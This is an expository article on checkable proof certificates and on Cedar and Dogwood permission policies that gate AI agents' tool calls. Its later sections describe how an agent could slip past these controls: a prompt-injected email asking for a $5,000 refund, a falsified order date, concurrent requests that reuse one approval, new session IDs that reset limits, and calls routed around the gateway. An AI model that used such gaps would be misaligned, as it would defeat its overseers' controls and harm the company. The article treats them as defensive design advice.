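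Shahin (2026), in *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean*, illustrates the difference with a fact and a rule in Datalog extended with arithmetic:

1. R(0).
2. If R(x), then R(x + 1).

A program that tries to list everything that follows from R(0) and the rule will never finish. But R(77) has a proof with 78 steps (the fact R(0) and 77 uses of the rule), which a checker can verify almost instantly.

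The same applies to existential rules, which can require unnamed individuals, as in "every software agent has a supervisor, who is also a software agent". The standard method for such rules, the chase, creates a new individual whenever a rule requires one. *The Chase in Lean* (Gerlach, 2026) describes the method as sound and complete but possibly non-terminating. Whenever the chase derives a conclusion, a record of the steps can serve as a certificate.

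A designer can therefore use an undecidable language and still trust each answer individually, although the reasoner may never return one. No program can compute, from the premises and the conclusion, a limit on how long a proof might have to be. If one could, we could try every proof up to that length, and first-order entailment would be decidable.

### A derivation in Datalog

Suppose the payments office records transfers between accounts and wants to know where money can end up. It uses two rules:

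1. If sends(x, y), then reaches(x, y).
2. If reaches(x, y) and reaches(y, z), then reaches(x, z).

The recorded facts are sends(a, b), sends(b, c) and sends(c, d). An engine that derives reaches(a, d) can output a derivation tree, in which the children of each fact are the facts it came from:

- reaches(a, d), by rule 2
  - reaches(a, c), by rule 2
    - reaches(a, b), by rule 1
      - sends(a, b), recorded
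    - reaches(b, c), by rule 1
      - sends(b, c), recorded
  - reaches(c, d), by rule 1
    - sends(c, d), recorded

The checker that Tantow and colleagues wrote starts at the top:

1. It looks for a rule whose relation names match those of the node and its children, in order. Rule 2 does.
2. It matches the rule's conclusion, reaches(x, z), with reaches(a, d). This sets x to a and z to d.
3. It matches the first condition, reaches(x, y), with the first child, reaches(a, c). The value of x agrees, and y becomes c.
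4. It matches the second condition, reaches(y, z), with the second child, reaches(c, d). Both values agree, so the step is valid.
5. It does the same for each child. When it comes to a fact with no children, it looks for that fact in the database.

If the second child were reaches(b, d), y would have to be both c and b, so the checker would reject the tree. The check does not depend on how the engine found the tree. Tantow and colleagues proved in Lean that the checker accepts exactly the valid trees, and that a fact has a valid tree exactly when it follows from the rules and the database.

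Proof trees can become very large because they repeat the proof of a fact every time another step uses it. In one test, the rules used each intermediate result twice along a chain of 20 links. The tree was 313 MB and took 16 seconds to check, while a list that proved each fact once was 12 KB and took less than 0.1 seconds. When steps share proofs, the checker also has to rule out circular reasoning, since two facts whose proofs cite each other could pass every local test. Requiring each entry in the list to cite only earlier entries prevents this.

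Tantow and colleagues also tested a realistic case, the medical ontology GALEN, using Datalog rules that carry out EL saturation. The engine took 7.8 seconds to derive more than 1.8 million facts. Checking the proofs of 1,000 randomly chosen conclusions took 0.2 seconds. In these tests the proof files did not include the database, and the checker assumed that any fact without listed support was in it. In real use, the checker would need its own copy of the data, because otherwise a faulty engine could justify any conclusion by presenting it as a database fact.

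### Certificates for "does not follow"

Derivation trees would not have exposed the CozoDB error. The engine could have supplied a correct tree for node 1, and a missing answer has no tree to inspect. An engine that reports that a conclusion does not follow needs to supply a countermodel, a situation in which all the facts and rules are true and the conclusion is false.

In Datalog, the engine can simply hand over the full set of facts it has recorded or derived. To confirm that reaches(d, a) does not follow in the payments example, a checker takes the three sends facts and the six reaches facts and tests three things:

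- Every recorded fact is in the set.
- Whenever the conditions of a rule are in the set, so is its conclusion.
- The fact reaches(d, a) is not in the set.

All three hold, so the set describes a situation in which everything the office has stated is true and no money gets from d to a. In the CozoDB case, the second test would fail because the links from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 1 meet the conditions of the rule for node 0, but node 0 is missing from the results.

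This check usually takes more work than checking a tree. A tree contains only the facts that one proof uses, whereas a countermodel has to include the whole database. The checker also has to try every combination of facts that meets a rule's conditions. Tantow and colleagues implemented the check and proved it correct, but they call it a first version that lacks the optimizations needed for large sets.

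For ALC, a tableau reasoner can supply the finite situation it built, including any loops, as a certificate. But some satisfiable statements in larger description logics are true only in infinite situations, so the certificate would have to be a finite description of an infinite structure. In full first-order logic, no format can provide checkable certificates for every "no". If one did, a program could find every case where a conclusion doesn't follow by listing all the certificates, and no such program can exist.

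The kind of certificate a safety check needs depends on which answer lets the agent act. The payments program should require a derivation tree if it pays when it can derive a permission, and a countermodel if it pays when it cannot derive a prohibition.

### Checkers proved correct in Lean

Pseudo-Boolean solvers also produce certificates. They handle variables that are either 0 or 1, with constraints such as "this weighted sum must be at least 4". *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) describes a checker in Lean for these solvers' proofs. One of the test problems asks whether twelve items, of sizes 10, 9, 8, 8, 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4, fit into five bins of capacity 14. The sizes add up to exactly 70, so the total doesn't rule out a fit, and there are about 244 million ways to assign the items to bins. The items don't fit, which can be shown by dividing each size and the bin capacity by 4 and rounding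 down. Each bin then has room for at most 3 units, or 15 in all, but the four largest items take 2 units each and the other eight take 1 each, which makes 16. The proof format allows this kind of rounding as a step.

Szeider proved in Lean that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the constraints contradict each other. The largest proof in the tests had about 63,000 lines and took about 200 seconds to check, compared with 29 seconds for the solver to solve the problem. CakePB, another verified checker, took less than a second, but it outputs only a verdict, while the slower checker produces a theorem that later proofs in Lean can use.

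Model counting requires much larger certificates. A model counter reports how many assignments of true and false satisfy a formula, and no one can tell from the number alone whether it is right. The certificate contains a second version of the formula, rearranged so that counting is easy. If two parts joined by "and" share no variables, a program can multiply their counts. If two parts joined by "or" can never both be true, it can add their counts, after doubling a part's count for each variable that occurs only in the other part. The checker confirms that the two versions are equivalent and that the rearranged one meets these conditions, then calculates the count.

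*count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) uses such certificates to prove in Lean that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8. A Latin square of order 8 is an 8-by-8 grid in which each of eight symbols occurs once in every row and column. The proof uses 737 certificates that take up 7.9 terabytes, and Lean took about 90 hours to process them. Fichte and Szeider also tried 180 formulas from a model counting competition and obtained theorems for 96. For 83 of the other 84, the counter or the program that writes the certificates ran out of time or memory, so there was no certificate to check.

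They also compared their checker with two older ones. The older unverified checker, cpog-check, reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates. In one case it was off by 313,344 in a count of about 8.28 × 10¹⁸, an error too small to notice by looking. The program stores large numbers in blocks of nine decimal digits and simplifies them by dividing out powers of 2 and 5, but its choice of power was based only on the last block. In 1,000,001,024, for example, the last block is 1,024, which is divisible by 2¹⁰. The whole number is divisible only by 2⁹, so dividing it by 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder, which the program discarded. Changing one line of code fixed the problem.

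The older verified checker gave the right count every time, but its correctness proof relied on two unproved lemmas. Fichte and Szeider supplied proofs that made the lemmas unnecessary.

Even a verified checker depends on other software. Both of the new tools run their checkers as compiled code, so an error in Lean's compiler could in principle lead to a false theorem. Lean can avoid this by checking every step in its kernel, the small program at its core, but that is far slower. One small puzzle took 24 seconds in the kernel and 16 milliseconds in compiled code. Fichte and Szeider also tested their checker on more than twelve million small certificates, most of them damaged on purpose, and it accepted only those with the correct count.

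### Proofs by language models

A language model can also write certificates. If a checker examines every step, a mistake by the model leads to a rejected proof rather than a wrong answer.

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, tested how often models get such proofs right. They gave eight models conclusions of the form "every A is a B" from SNOMED CT, the food ontology Foodon and GO-Plus, an extended version of the Gene Ontology. Each conclusion came with the axioms needed to prove it and an equal number of irrelevant ones. The models had three tasks:

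- **Extraction:** pick out the axioms that the proof needs.
- **Simplification:** reduce each of those axioms to the part that matters.
- **Derivation:** write a proof in steps.

The reasoner ELK tested whether each step in a derivation followed from its premises. A derivation counted as correct only if every step was valid and the last one reached the conclusion.

OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did very well at extraction, averaging over 95% overlap with the correct set of axioms on all three ontologies. The next table shows the share of all conclusions for which each model wrote a fully correct derivation when its prompt included a worked example and a list of inference rules. Answers in the wrong format count as failures.

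| Model | SNOMED CT | GO-Plus | Foodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 78% | 98% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Magistral-Small | 11% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 25% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 8% | 17% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-8B | 1% | 6% | 3% |

Many conclusions in GO-Plus and Foodon need only a chain of the form "every A is a B, every B is a C", while SNOMED CT has more complicated definitions. Without the example and the rules, o4-mini scored 74% on SNOMED CT. Its score fell to 35% with twenty irrelevant axioms for every relevant one, and to 17% on a separate set of conclusions that need more than simple chains.

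These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. There is also little reason to use a language model for this job, since ELK can classify the whole of SNOMED CT in seconds. Models could be more useful for writing proofs in languages where searching for one is slow or may never end, as long as a checker exists for the proofs.

Yang and colleagues also removed some of the necessary axioms and asked o4-mini whether the rest were enough. It was usually right, with an F1 score of about 0.93. But when it answered that they were not enough, it gave no countermodel, so a checker had nothing to confirm.

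### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A valid certificate may prove a statement nobody intended. Szeider points out that a mistake in writing the constraints can make them contradictory even when the original problem has a solution.

For mathematical problems, a further proof can close much of this gap. Fichte and Szeider define a Latin square in a few lines of Lean and prove that the squares correspond one to one with the assignments that satisfy their formula. A reader then has to trust the short definition but not the long formula. Nobody can give a proof like this for a payments office, because there is no mathematical definition of what its staff want to know.

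Suppose a sent money to b in March, b sent money to c in February, and c sent money to d in January. The derivation tree for reaches(a, d) is valid and every recorded fact in it is true. But none of a's money can have reached d, because b and c made their transfers before a did. The rules don't mention dates, so a checker cannot detect the problem, and a person has to notice that the order of the transfers matters.

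## Permission rules for AI agents

Much of the everyday control over an AI agent needs only rules about who may use which tool and with what inputs. Programmers call this authorization. Companies often scatter these rules through ordinary program code, where it is hard to find out what they jointly allow. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a language made for writing such rules. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, designed Cedar so that a program can answer questions about every request that a set of rules could allow. The language is open source, and AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among Cedar's adopters.

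### Permit and forbid

A Cedar policy is a single rule that permits or forbids something. Every request names a principal (who is asking), an action, and a resource (what the action applies to). It also has a context, which holds further details such as the inputs to a tool. AWS's documentation often uses refunds as an example. With Teller as the agent and the names shortened, the policy looks like this:

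```
permit (principal, action == Action::"processRefund", resource)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "teller"
};
```

A tag is a labeled piece of information about the principal, and && means "and". The policy lets Teller process refunds of less than $500.

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies to it and no forbid policy does. Cashier therefore cannot refund anything, even though no policy forbids it. Suppose the office adds a policy that forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Teller could then no longer refund $450 on such an order, because one forbid policy overrides any number of permits. The sequence of the policies makes no difference.

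*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) defines a Cedar policy as applying only if its condition evaluates to true. If the evaluation ends in an error, for instance because the policy refers to an input that does not exist, the policy does not apply. An error in a permit policy therefore causes Cedar to refuse legitimate requests, while a forbid policy with the same error blocks nothing.

### What Cedar leaves out

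Cedar has no general loops, so evaluating a policy always finishes. Evaluation also has no side effects, such as changing data or sending a message. A policy cannot remember earlier requests, so the same request with the same records always gets the same decision. AWS's *Limitations* adds that Cedar has no floating-point numbers and no regular expressions, a notation for complicated text patterns.

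Because Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, the $500 limit applies to each refund separately, and Teller could refund $450 ten times in a row. AWS also supports a newer language, Dogwood, whose policies can depend on what happened earlier in the same session, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

In Cedar, it is decidable whether two sets of policies always give the same results. Rego, a popular language for the same job, is based on Datalog. Although Datalog reasoning always ends, Cutler and colleagues point out that the equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable, so no algorithm can always tell whether two programs give the same results on every set of facts. A company that tidied up its rules in Datalog could test the new version on as many requests as it liked and still not know whether it always agrees with the old one.

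The restrictions also help make decisions fast. Cutler and colleagues found that Cedar's typical decision was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's on three example applications.

### From a policy to a formula

Before a policy takes effect, a program called the validator can check it against a schema. The schema lists the kinds of entity that policies may refer to (such as users, teams and documents), their attributes, and the inputs for each action.

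The validator checks the policy separately for each action. Suppose a policy leaves the action open and has the condition "the action is processRefund and the amount is less than 500". For the action lookUpOrder, which has no amount, the first half of the condition is always false, so the validator ignores the second half instead of reporting a missing input. A policy must test for an optional attribute before reading it, which is why hasTag comes before getTag in Teller's policy.

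A policy can easily fail this check. A sample policy in AWS's *Policy create and update* forbids refunds when context.amount is over 1,000. But AWS's *Schema constraints* requires policies to read a tool's inputs from context.input, so the validator should reject the sample. Without a validator, the policy would cause an error on every request and forbid nothing.

Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean that evaluating a validated policy never fails because of a wrong type or a missing attribute if the records fit the schema. Arithmetic can still cause errors. Cedar's integers have 64 bits, so the largest is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. Suppose a policy forbids refunds when the amount plus the shipping cost is over $1,000. If the language model's request contains the largest possible amount plus $1 for shipping, the addition fails and the forbid policy does not apply. Teller's permit policy would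 still not allow the refund, because it has its own limit. Putting limits in the permit policies as well is therefore safer.

A program called the symbolic compiler translates validated policies into formulas for an SMT solver. For Teller's policy, the formula is essentially

hasUsername(p) ∧ username(p) = "teller" ∧ a < 500,

where p is an unknown principal and a is an unknown 64-bit integer. The solver may choose any values for p and a. It may also choose what the functions hasUsername and username return, as long as the same input always gives the same output. The formula therefore covers every possible request and every possible set of user records.

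To find out whether the policy could ever allow a refund of $500 or more, a program adds the constraint a ≥ 500 and uses the solver to check whether the result is satisfiable. It is not, so the policy never allows such a refund. If the program adds a < 0 instead, the solver finds a solution such as a = −1. The policy therefore permits negative refunds, which its author may never have considered. The effect of a negative refund depends on the refund tool.

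The formulas contain no quantifiers, and Cedar's designers chose its types and operations so that satisfiability is decidable. Satisfiability is still NP-hard, because Cedar's "and", "or" and "not" can express any formula of propositional logic. Comparing two large sets of policies could therefore take a long time in the worst case. But the comparison happens when someone changes the policies, not while an agent waits for a decision. In the 2024 tests, which compared original and rewritten policies for three example applications, encoding and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

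### Two teams that contain each other

Cedar's operator "in" tests whether one entity belongs to another, either directly or through a chain of groups. A policy about the finance department can therefore cover every team inside it. The groups must form a hierarchy without cycles, and this requirement is hard to express in a decidable way. Cutler and colleagues illustrate the problem with this condition:

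Team A is in Team B, and Team B is in Team A.

The condition can never be true, so an analysis should report that a policy with this condition never applies. Let anc(t) be the set of groups that contain t. The condition becomes

B ∈ anc(A) ∧ A ∈ anc(B).

If anc is unconstrained, the solver can set anc(A) = {B} and anc(B) = {A}, and the analysis reports that the policy can apply. This is a false alarm, because no legitimate hierarchy contains such a cycle.

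One way to prevent it is to state the requirements for all groups:

- ∀t: t ∉ anc(t).
- ∀s ∀t: if t ∈ anc(s), then anc(t) ⊆ anc(s).

These statements rule out the cycle, but they contain quantifiers, which make the encoding undecidable.

Cutler and colleagues instead state the requirements only for the entities that the condition can examine, which they call its footprint. Here the footprint is A and B, so four statements are enough:

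- A ∉ anc(A).
- B ∉ anc(B).
- If B ∈ anc(A), then anc(B) ⊆ anc(A).
- If A ∈ anc(B), then anc(A) ⊆ anc(B).

The condition requires B ∈ anc(A), so everything in anc(B) is also in anc(A). It also requires A ∈ anc(B), so A ∈ anc(A), which contradicts the first statement. The formula is unsatisfiable, and the analysis correctly reports that the policy never applies.

A footprint can also include expressions whose values are unknown, such as "the principal" or "the owner of the resource". A policy has finite length, so it contains finitely many such expressions, and the compiler needs only finitely many quantifier-free statements.

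The solver may still return a situation with a cycle outside the footprint. In Torlak's online school example, the solver makes the course category "All" its own ancestor. Torlak's method repairs such situations by keeping the ancestors of every entity in the footprint and removing the ancestors of all others. An entity with no ancestors cannot be part of a cycle, and the policy's result stays the same because evaluating the policy never used the removed ancestors.

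DL-safe rules similarly apply only to named individuals, so they miss some conclusions about unnamed ones. Restricting the hierarchy requirements to the footprint, however, loses nothing, because a Cedar condition cannot search for any entity that has a given property.

### The proof in Lean

The main theorem about the encoding in the 2024 paper concerns equivalence. Take two validated conditions, e₁ and e₂, and let F be the formula stating that exactly one of them is true, together with the footprint statements. The theorem says that F is unsatisfiable if and only if, for every request and every set of records that fits the schema and contains no cycles, e₁ and e₂ are either both true or both not true. (A condition that causes an error counts as not true.)

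The "only if" direction is soundness, meaning that if the solver finds no difference between the conditions, there is none. The "if" direction is completeness, meaning that if the solver finds a difference, some possible request produces it. Zelkova, an older AWS tool for analyzing access to AWS services, is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms.

In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved soundness and completeness only on paper, and a Lean proof was under way. AWS announced Lean proofs of both properties in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* in June 2025, when it released its open-source analysis tools. Torlak describes the finished proofs, which cover all features of Cedar 4.4. Cedar's documentation of the proofs states the theorems for whole sets of policies as well as for single conditions.

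Torlak, also an author of the 2024 paper, writes that its pen-and-paper proof covered only the compiler. No method yet existed for turning the solver's solution, which may describe infinitely many entities, into a finite set of Cedar records, so nobody could prove that every difference an analysis reported was real. The new method repairs the hierarchy and chooses a finite set of entities that includes everything the policies and the request refer to.

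The proof for the compiler rests on two facts:

- If a request and its records contain no unknowns, the compiler gives the same result as Cedar's ordinary evaluation.
- Compiling a policy and then filling in the unknowns gives the same result as filling them in first and then compiling.

Together they imply that the formula has the right value whatever values the solver assigns. The final step takes four lines of Lean, but the whole development has about 2,200 lines of program and 21,700 lines of proof.

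The theorems assume that the SMT solver is correct. AWS uses cvc5, one of the two solvers in which Sun and colleagues found bugs. If the solver reports that two sets of policies differ on a request, a program can check this by running the request through Cedar's ordinary evaluation. Checking a report of no difference would require a certificate from the solver.

AWS's production service is also a separate program, written in Rust. It has no correctness proof of its own, but AWS tests it every day against the Lean version on random inputs. By 2024, random testing had found nearly two dozen bugs in Cedar, some of them presumably in parts that people had already reviewed.

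### Between an agent and its tools

AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could use Cedar policies to control their agents' tool calls. A program called the gateway sits between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a refund through the system:

1. The language model writes a tool call that asks for a refund of $450 on order 12345.
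2. The gateway receives the call, along with a token that identifies the user on whose authority the agent is acting.
3. The gateway builds a Cedar request. It takes the principal and the tags from the token, the action from the name of the tool, and the context from the inputs that the model wrote.
4. The policy engine evaluates the policies, and the gateway either passes the call to the tool or refuses it.

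This check applies whatever the model does. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions to refund $5,000, an attack known as prompt injection. The model may attempt the refund, but the gateway will block the call. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway also omits a tool from the list it sends to the agent if the policies would block every call to it. However, administrators can set the policy engine to log its decisions without enforcing them, in which case the $5,000 refund would go through.

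AgentCore generates the schema from the tool descriptions, so adding a tool changes the schema and can invalidate an earlier analysis. Cutler and colleagues give an example with two versions of a policy, one that names individual actions and one that also covers any actions grouped under them. The versions are equivalent until somebody adds an action to one of the groups. In AgentCore, every tool belongs to a common group of actions, so a policy that permits the whole group also permits any tool added later.

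### Finding mistakes before a policy takes effect

Administrators can write Cedar policies themselves or describe them in English and have a language model translate them. The validator checks the model's draft against the schema. Cedar Analysis, which combines the symbolic compiler with an SMT solver, then looks for logical mistakes, and the results guide the model's corrections. AWS reports that this feedback makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. Its examples include these four mistakes:

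| Policy or change | Problem |
|---|---|
| Permit refunds if the customer's tier is Gold and Platinum | Nobody has both tiers, so the policy permits nothing |
| Permit bulk discounts if the quantity is at least 100, or less than 100, or the customer is Platinum | The policy permits every bulk discount |
| Permit Gold refunds under $100, but forbid Gold and Platinum refunds under $500 | The forbid policy cancels the permit policy |
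| Permit discounts on 50 or more items except limited editions, then narrow the exception to orders over 200 | The change permits more than before |

To find the conflict in the third row, the solver searches for a request to which the permit policy applies and the forbid policy does not. None exists, because any refund that meets the permit policy is for a Gold customer and under $100, so it also meets the forbid policy. The analysis therefore reports that the permit policy has no effect. It does not show which policy is wrong. Whoever wrote the forbid policy may have meant refunds over $500.

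To compare an old set of policies with a new one, the analysis uses a solver to look for a request that only the new set allows and a request that only the old set allows. If only the first kind exists, the new set is more permissive. This is the case in the last row of the table, where only the new set allows an order for 73 limited-edition items and there is no request that only the old set allows. If only the second kind exists, the new set is less permissive. If neither kind exists, the sets are equivalent, and if both exist, neither set allows everything the other does.

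Rewriting a policy can also remove permissions by accident. In *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing site has one policy that lets people see their own photos and any image files that are not private. Someone splits it into three simpler policies, one of which forbids access to private photos. Comparing the two versions shows that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the exception for private photos into the policy that permits access to other people's images restores the original permissions.

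Torlak also tested an analysis tool on eight sets of example policies published by Cedar's developers. The tool found two possible mistakes in each of three sets, such as a policy that another policy made redundant. For each set, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

The analysis is optional when an administrator adds a policy to AgentCore directly. Schema checks always run, but AgentCore rejects a policy for logical mistakes only if the administrator has chosen the strict setting. With the other setting, it would accept the policy for customers who are both Gold and Platinum.

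### What the proofs assume

Cedar Analysis can prove, for example, that the policies never allow Teller to refund $500 or more under a given schema. This protects the company's money only if several things outside the proof are also true.

The policy must match what the office wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement as "$500 or less", but the policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The policy passes the validator and contains no logical mistake. Comparing it with a version that uses "at most 500" would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to suspect the mistake and write that version.

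Concrete examples may help people notice such mistakes. AWS Greenlight, a service in preview, uses a language model to draft policies from a company's documents and records. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that a team can see which recorded tool calls a change would block before accepting it. If a past refund of exactly $500 is among them, someone may see the problem. The records are less useful for rare or new kinds of request.

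The information in the request must also be true. The token comes from the company's login system, so the model cannot change it, though it may be out of date. The model itself writes the tool's inputs. This is harmless for the amount, because the policy checks the same number that the tool will refund. But one of AWS's sample policies forbids a refund if more than 90 days have passed since the order date, and it reads that date from the tool's inputs. If the model gives a recent date for an old order, whether by mistake or because of a prompt injection, the policy will allow the refund. The office could avoid this by having the refund tool look up the date from the order number.

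Finally, every call must pass through the gateway. AWS states that enforcement covers the traffic routed through it, so Cedar cannot block calls that reach the bank by another route. Greenlight can also deploy its policies to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent runs, and it denies access to network destinations by default. This closes some of the other routes for an agent inside the sandbox.

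Many companies also run agents outside AWS. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that the industry had not fully solved how to govern agents across several providers. Van der Hout also advised customers to find independent ways to test a provider's controls.

AWS also recommends checking permissions at the services that agents use. *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an approach in which each request carries the user's identity, and databases and other services refuse requests for anything the user isn't allowed to see. If the bank's own system enforced Teller's refund limit in this way, it would still check a call that bypassed the gateway.

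## Rules about sequences of actions

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so it cannot limit how many $450 refunds Teller makes, even if every call passes through the gateway. The payments office might also want a supervisor to approve each payment before Teller makes it, or want to stop an agent that has read customer files from sending anything outside the company. Under these rules, whether an action is allowed depends on what happened earlier.

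All of these rules are safety properties, requirements that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs within a finite run, so a monitor, a program that watches actions as they happen, can stop the action that would complete it. No finite run violates the rule "Every refund request eventually gets an answer", because the answer may still come however long the customer has waited. A two-day deadline would make this rule a safety property, but blocking Teller's actions would not produce an answer.

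A programmer can make Cedar take account of past actions by keeping a running total in software outside Cedar and including it in each request. The policy then needs only a simple comparison. The Dogwood language moves this bookkeeping into the policy.

### Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood as open source in August 2026. Every Cedar policy is also a Dogwood policy with the same meaning, but Dogwood adds temporal conditions, which can refer to earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter evaluates each temporal condition against the history and puts the result in the request's context. Cedar then makes the decision as usual.

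AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event that a tool call can add to the history:

- **Request:** the policies allowed the call. The request under evaluation also counts.
- **Response:** the tool finished successfully. This event includes the tool's output.
- **Error:** the policies refused the call, or the tool failed.

Here is a policy based on one of AWS's examples, with the names shortened and a compulsory field left out:

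```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"lookUpAccount"::response{
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

The gateway permits a transfer only if a lookup in the past hour returned the receiving account. If the language model invents an account number, no lookup will match it, so the gateway will refuse the transfer.

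The conditions are written in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" refers to operators such as "formerly" and "since", "metric" to time limits, and "first-order" to variables that can stand for things such as accounts and amounts. The most useful operator is "φ since ψ", which means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every event after that. A typical use is to limit an approval to one transfer by requiring that no transfer has finished since the last approval.

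A monitor can evaluate "since" without rereading the history, because φ since ψ is true at the current event exactly when

- ψ is true now, or
- φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous event.

A monitor can check a condition without variables or time limits by storing one bit. With a one-hour limit, it can store the time of the latest suitable ψ, and a condition about accounts may need one such record for each account. Running totals need more storage because the monitor has to remove old amounts from the window. InfoQ reports that the time Dogwood takes to evaluate a condition can depend on the length of the history.

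### Three transfers at once

Suppose Teller may transfer at most $5,000 in total and requests three transfers of $2,000 at almost the same moment. InfoQ reports that AWS uses this example to warn about the choice between request and response events. The next table compares two ways of writing the limit: adding the current amount to the finished transfers, or adding up all requests, including the current one.

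| Transfer | Finished transfers plus this one | Decision | All requests so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $2,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $2,000 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |

No transfer has finished when the other requests arrive, so the first rule allows $6,000 to be sent. If Teller waited for each transfer to finish, both rules would block the third, so a developer who tested them one call at a time would notice no difference. A smaller disadvantage of counting requests is that a transfer the bank rejects still uses up part of the limit.

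The single-use approval has the same problem. If Teller requests two transfers right after an approval, the gateway checks both before either has finished, so both get through on one approval. Changing "response" to "request" does not help, because the current request would then count as a transfer since the approval, and the rule would never permit a transfer. A better rule would refuse a transfer when the number of transfer requests, including the current one, exceeds the number of approvals.

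AWS advises developers to wait for one action's response before requesting another action that depends on it. This advice is reasonable for a well-behaved program, but a rule meant to contain a misbehaving agent should not rely on the agent to wait.

AWS notes that "count" counts events rather than people, so one supervisor who approves a payment twice would satisfy a rule that requires two approvals. The open-source version of Dogwood has a separate operator for counting distinct values.

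### Where the history begins and ends

In AgentCore, each history belongs to one session and goes back at most 24 hours. The calling program chooses the session ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that starting a new session starts a new count. If Teller can open three sessions, a limit of $5,000 per session allows $15,000 in total, so the agent must not control the software that assigns session IDs.

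AWS gives conflicting accounts of what happens when a request has no session ID. Its documentation states that the request fails if any of the policies are temporal, while its *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) states that the service generates an ID. If the service generated a new ID for every call, each call would start with an empty history, and no running total would grow.

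Adding or changing a temporal policy ends all active sessions, which also resets their totals. Because of the 24-hour limit, Dogwood in AgentCore cannot enforce "no order gets two refunds" if the refunds are a week apart. To enforce that rule, the refund tool should check the order's record.

A history can also miss events. AWS has built Dogwood into Strands Box, a sandbox that restricts what an agent can do on a developer's computer. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic are all recorded in one history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent reads a file of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. But developers can give the agent direct access to chosen files. The history does not record reads of those files, so they would not trigger the rule.

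### Seven rules for a banking agent

In its post about temporal policies, AWS writes seven rules for an agent that trades for a bank's clients. Among other things, the agent must fetch a current price before trading, a session's trades may not exceed $60,000 in total, and an adviser must approve each trade over $25,000. AWS writes all of these as permit policies and includes no forbid policies, so a request is allowed if it matches any one of them.

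The approval rule permits any trade under $25,000. The agent could therefore make three trades of $24,000, a total of $72,000, without a current price or an approval. The policy for the $60,000 limit would not have caught this, because it adds up amounts from price lookups instead of from trades.

The last rule is supposed to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser. The policy does the reverse, permitting trades unless there has been contact in the last 15 minutes. At the start of a session there has been no contact, so the policy would permit a trade of any size.

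The usual way to avoid the first mistake is to write one general permit policy and put each restriction in its own forbid policy. AWS's documentation does this for spending limits. The example has at least three serious mistakes in seven short rules, even though it comes from the company that makes the language. People who write temporal policies therefore need a way to check them before an agent runs.

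### Enforcing a rule and proving something about it

Temporal policies do not work with Cedar's automated analysis. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

To enforce a rule, the monitor evaluates it on one finite history in which every event is known. To prove that the agent can never trade more than $60,000 in a session, an analysis must consider every history the policies allow. Enforcement can be easy even when such a proof is impossible, just as running Datalog programs can be easy when comparing them is impossible.

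A simple analysis could treat each temporal condition as an unknown that is either true or false. If it found no request that breaks the company's requirement, no such request would exist. But it would raise false alarms because it would ignore how the conditions are related. For example, it would allow a case where a transfer happened in the last five minutes but not in the last hour.

No algorithm can perfectly analyze a temporal language that can compare unlimited counts. The proof uses counter machines, simple computers with two counters and a finite list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or tests whether the counter is zero to determine which instruction comes next. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts.

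Suppose an agent has one tool for each possible step of the machine, plus a tool called "halt". The value of a counter is the number of calls that add to it minus the number that subtract from it. Temporal rules can permit a step only if the previous call was the right one, and the "zero" branch of a test only if these two numbers are equal. The agent can then only imitate the machine, so the rules permit a call to "halt" at some point exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether an action might someday be permitted would therefore solve Minsky's problem. A 24-hour window does not avoid this unless the number of calls within it is also limited.

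A program can still check all histories up to a fixed length. For three calls, it can make three copies of the variables for a request, write the temporal conditions in terms of them, and give the result to an SMT solver. This check would have found the three trades of $24,000, but it would not show that the rules are safe for four calls.

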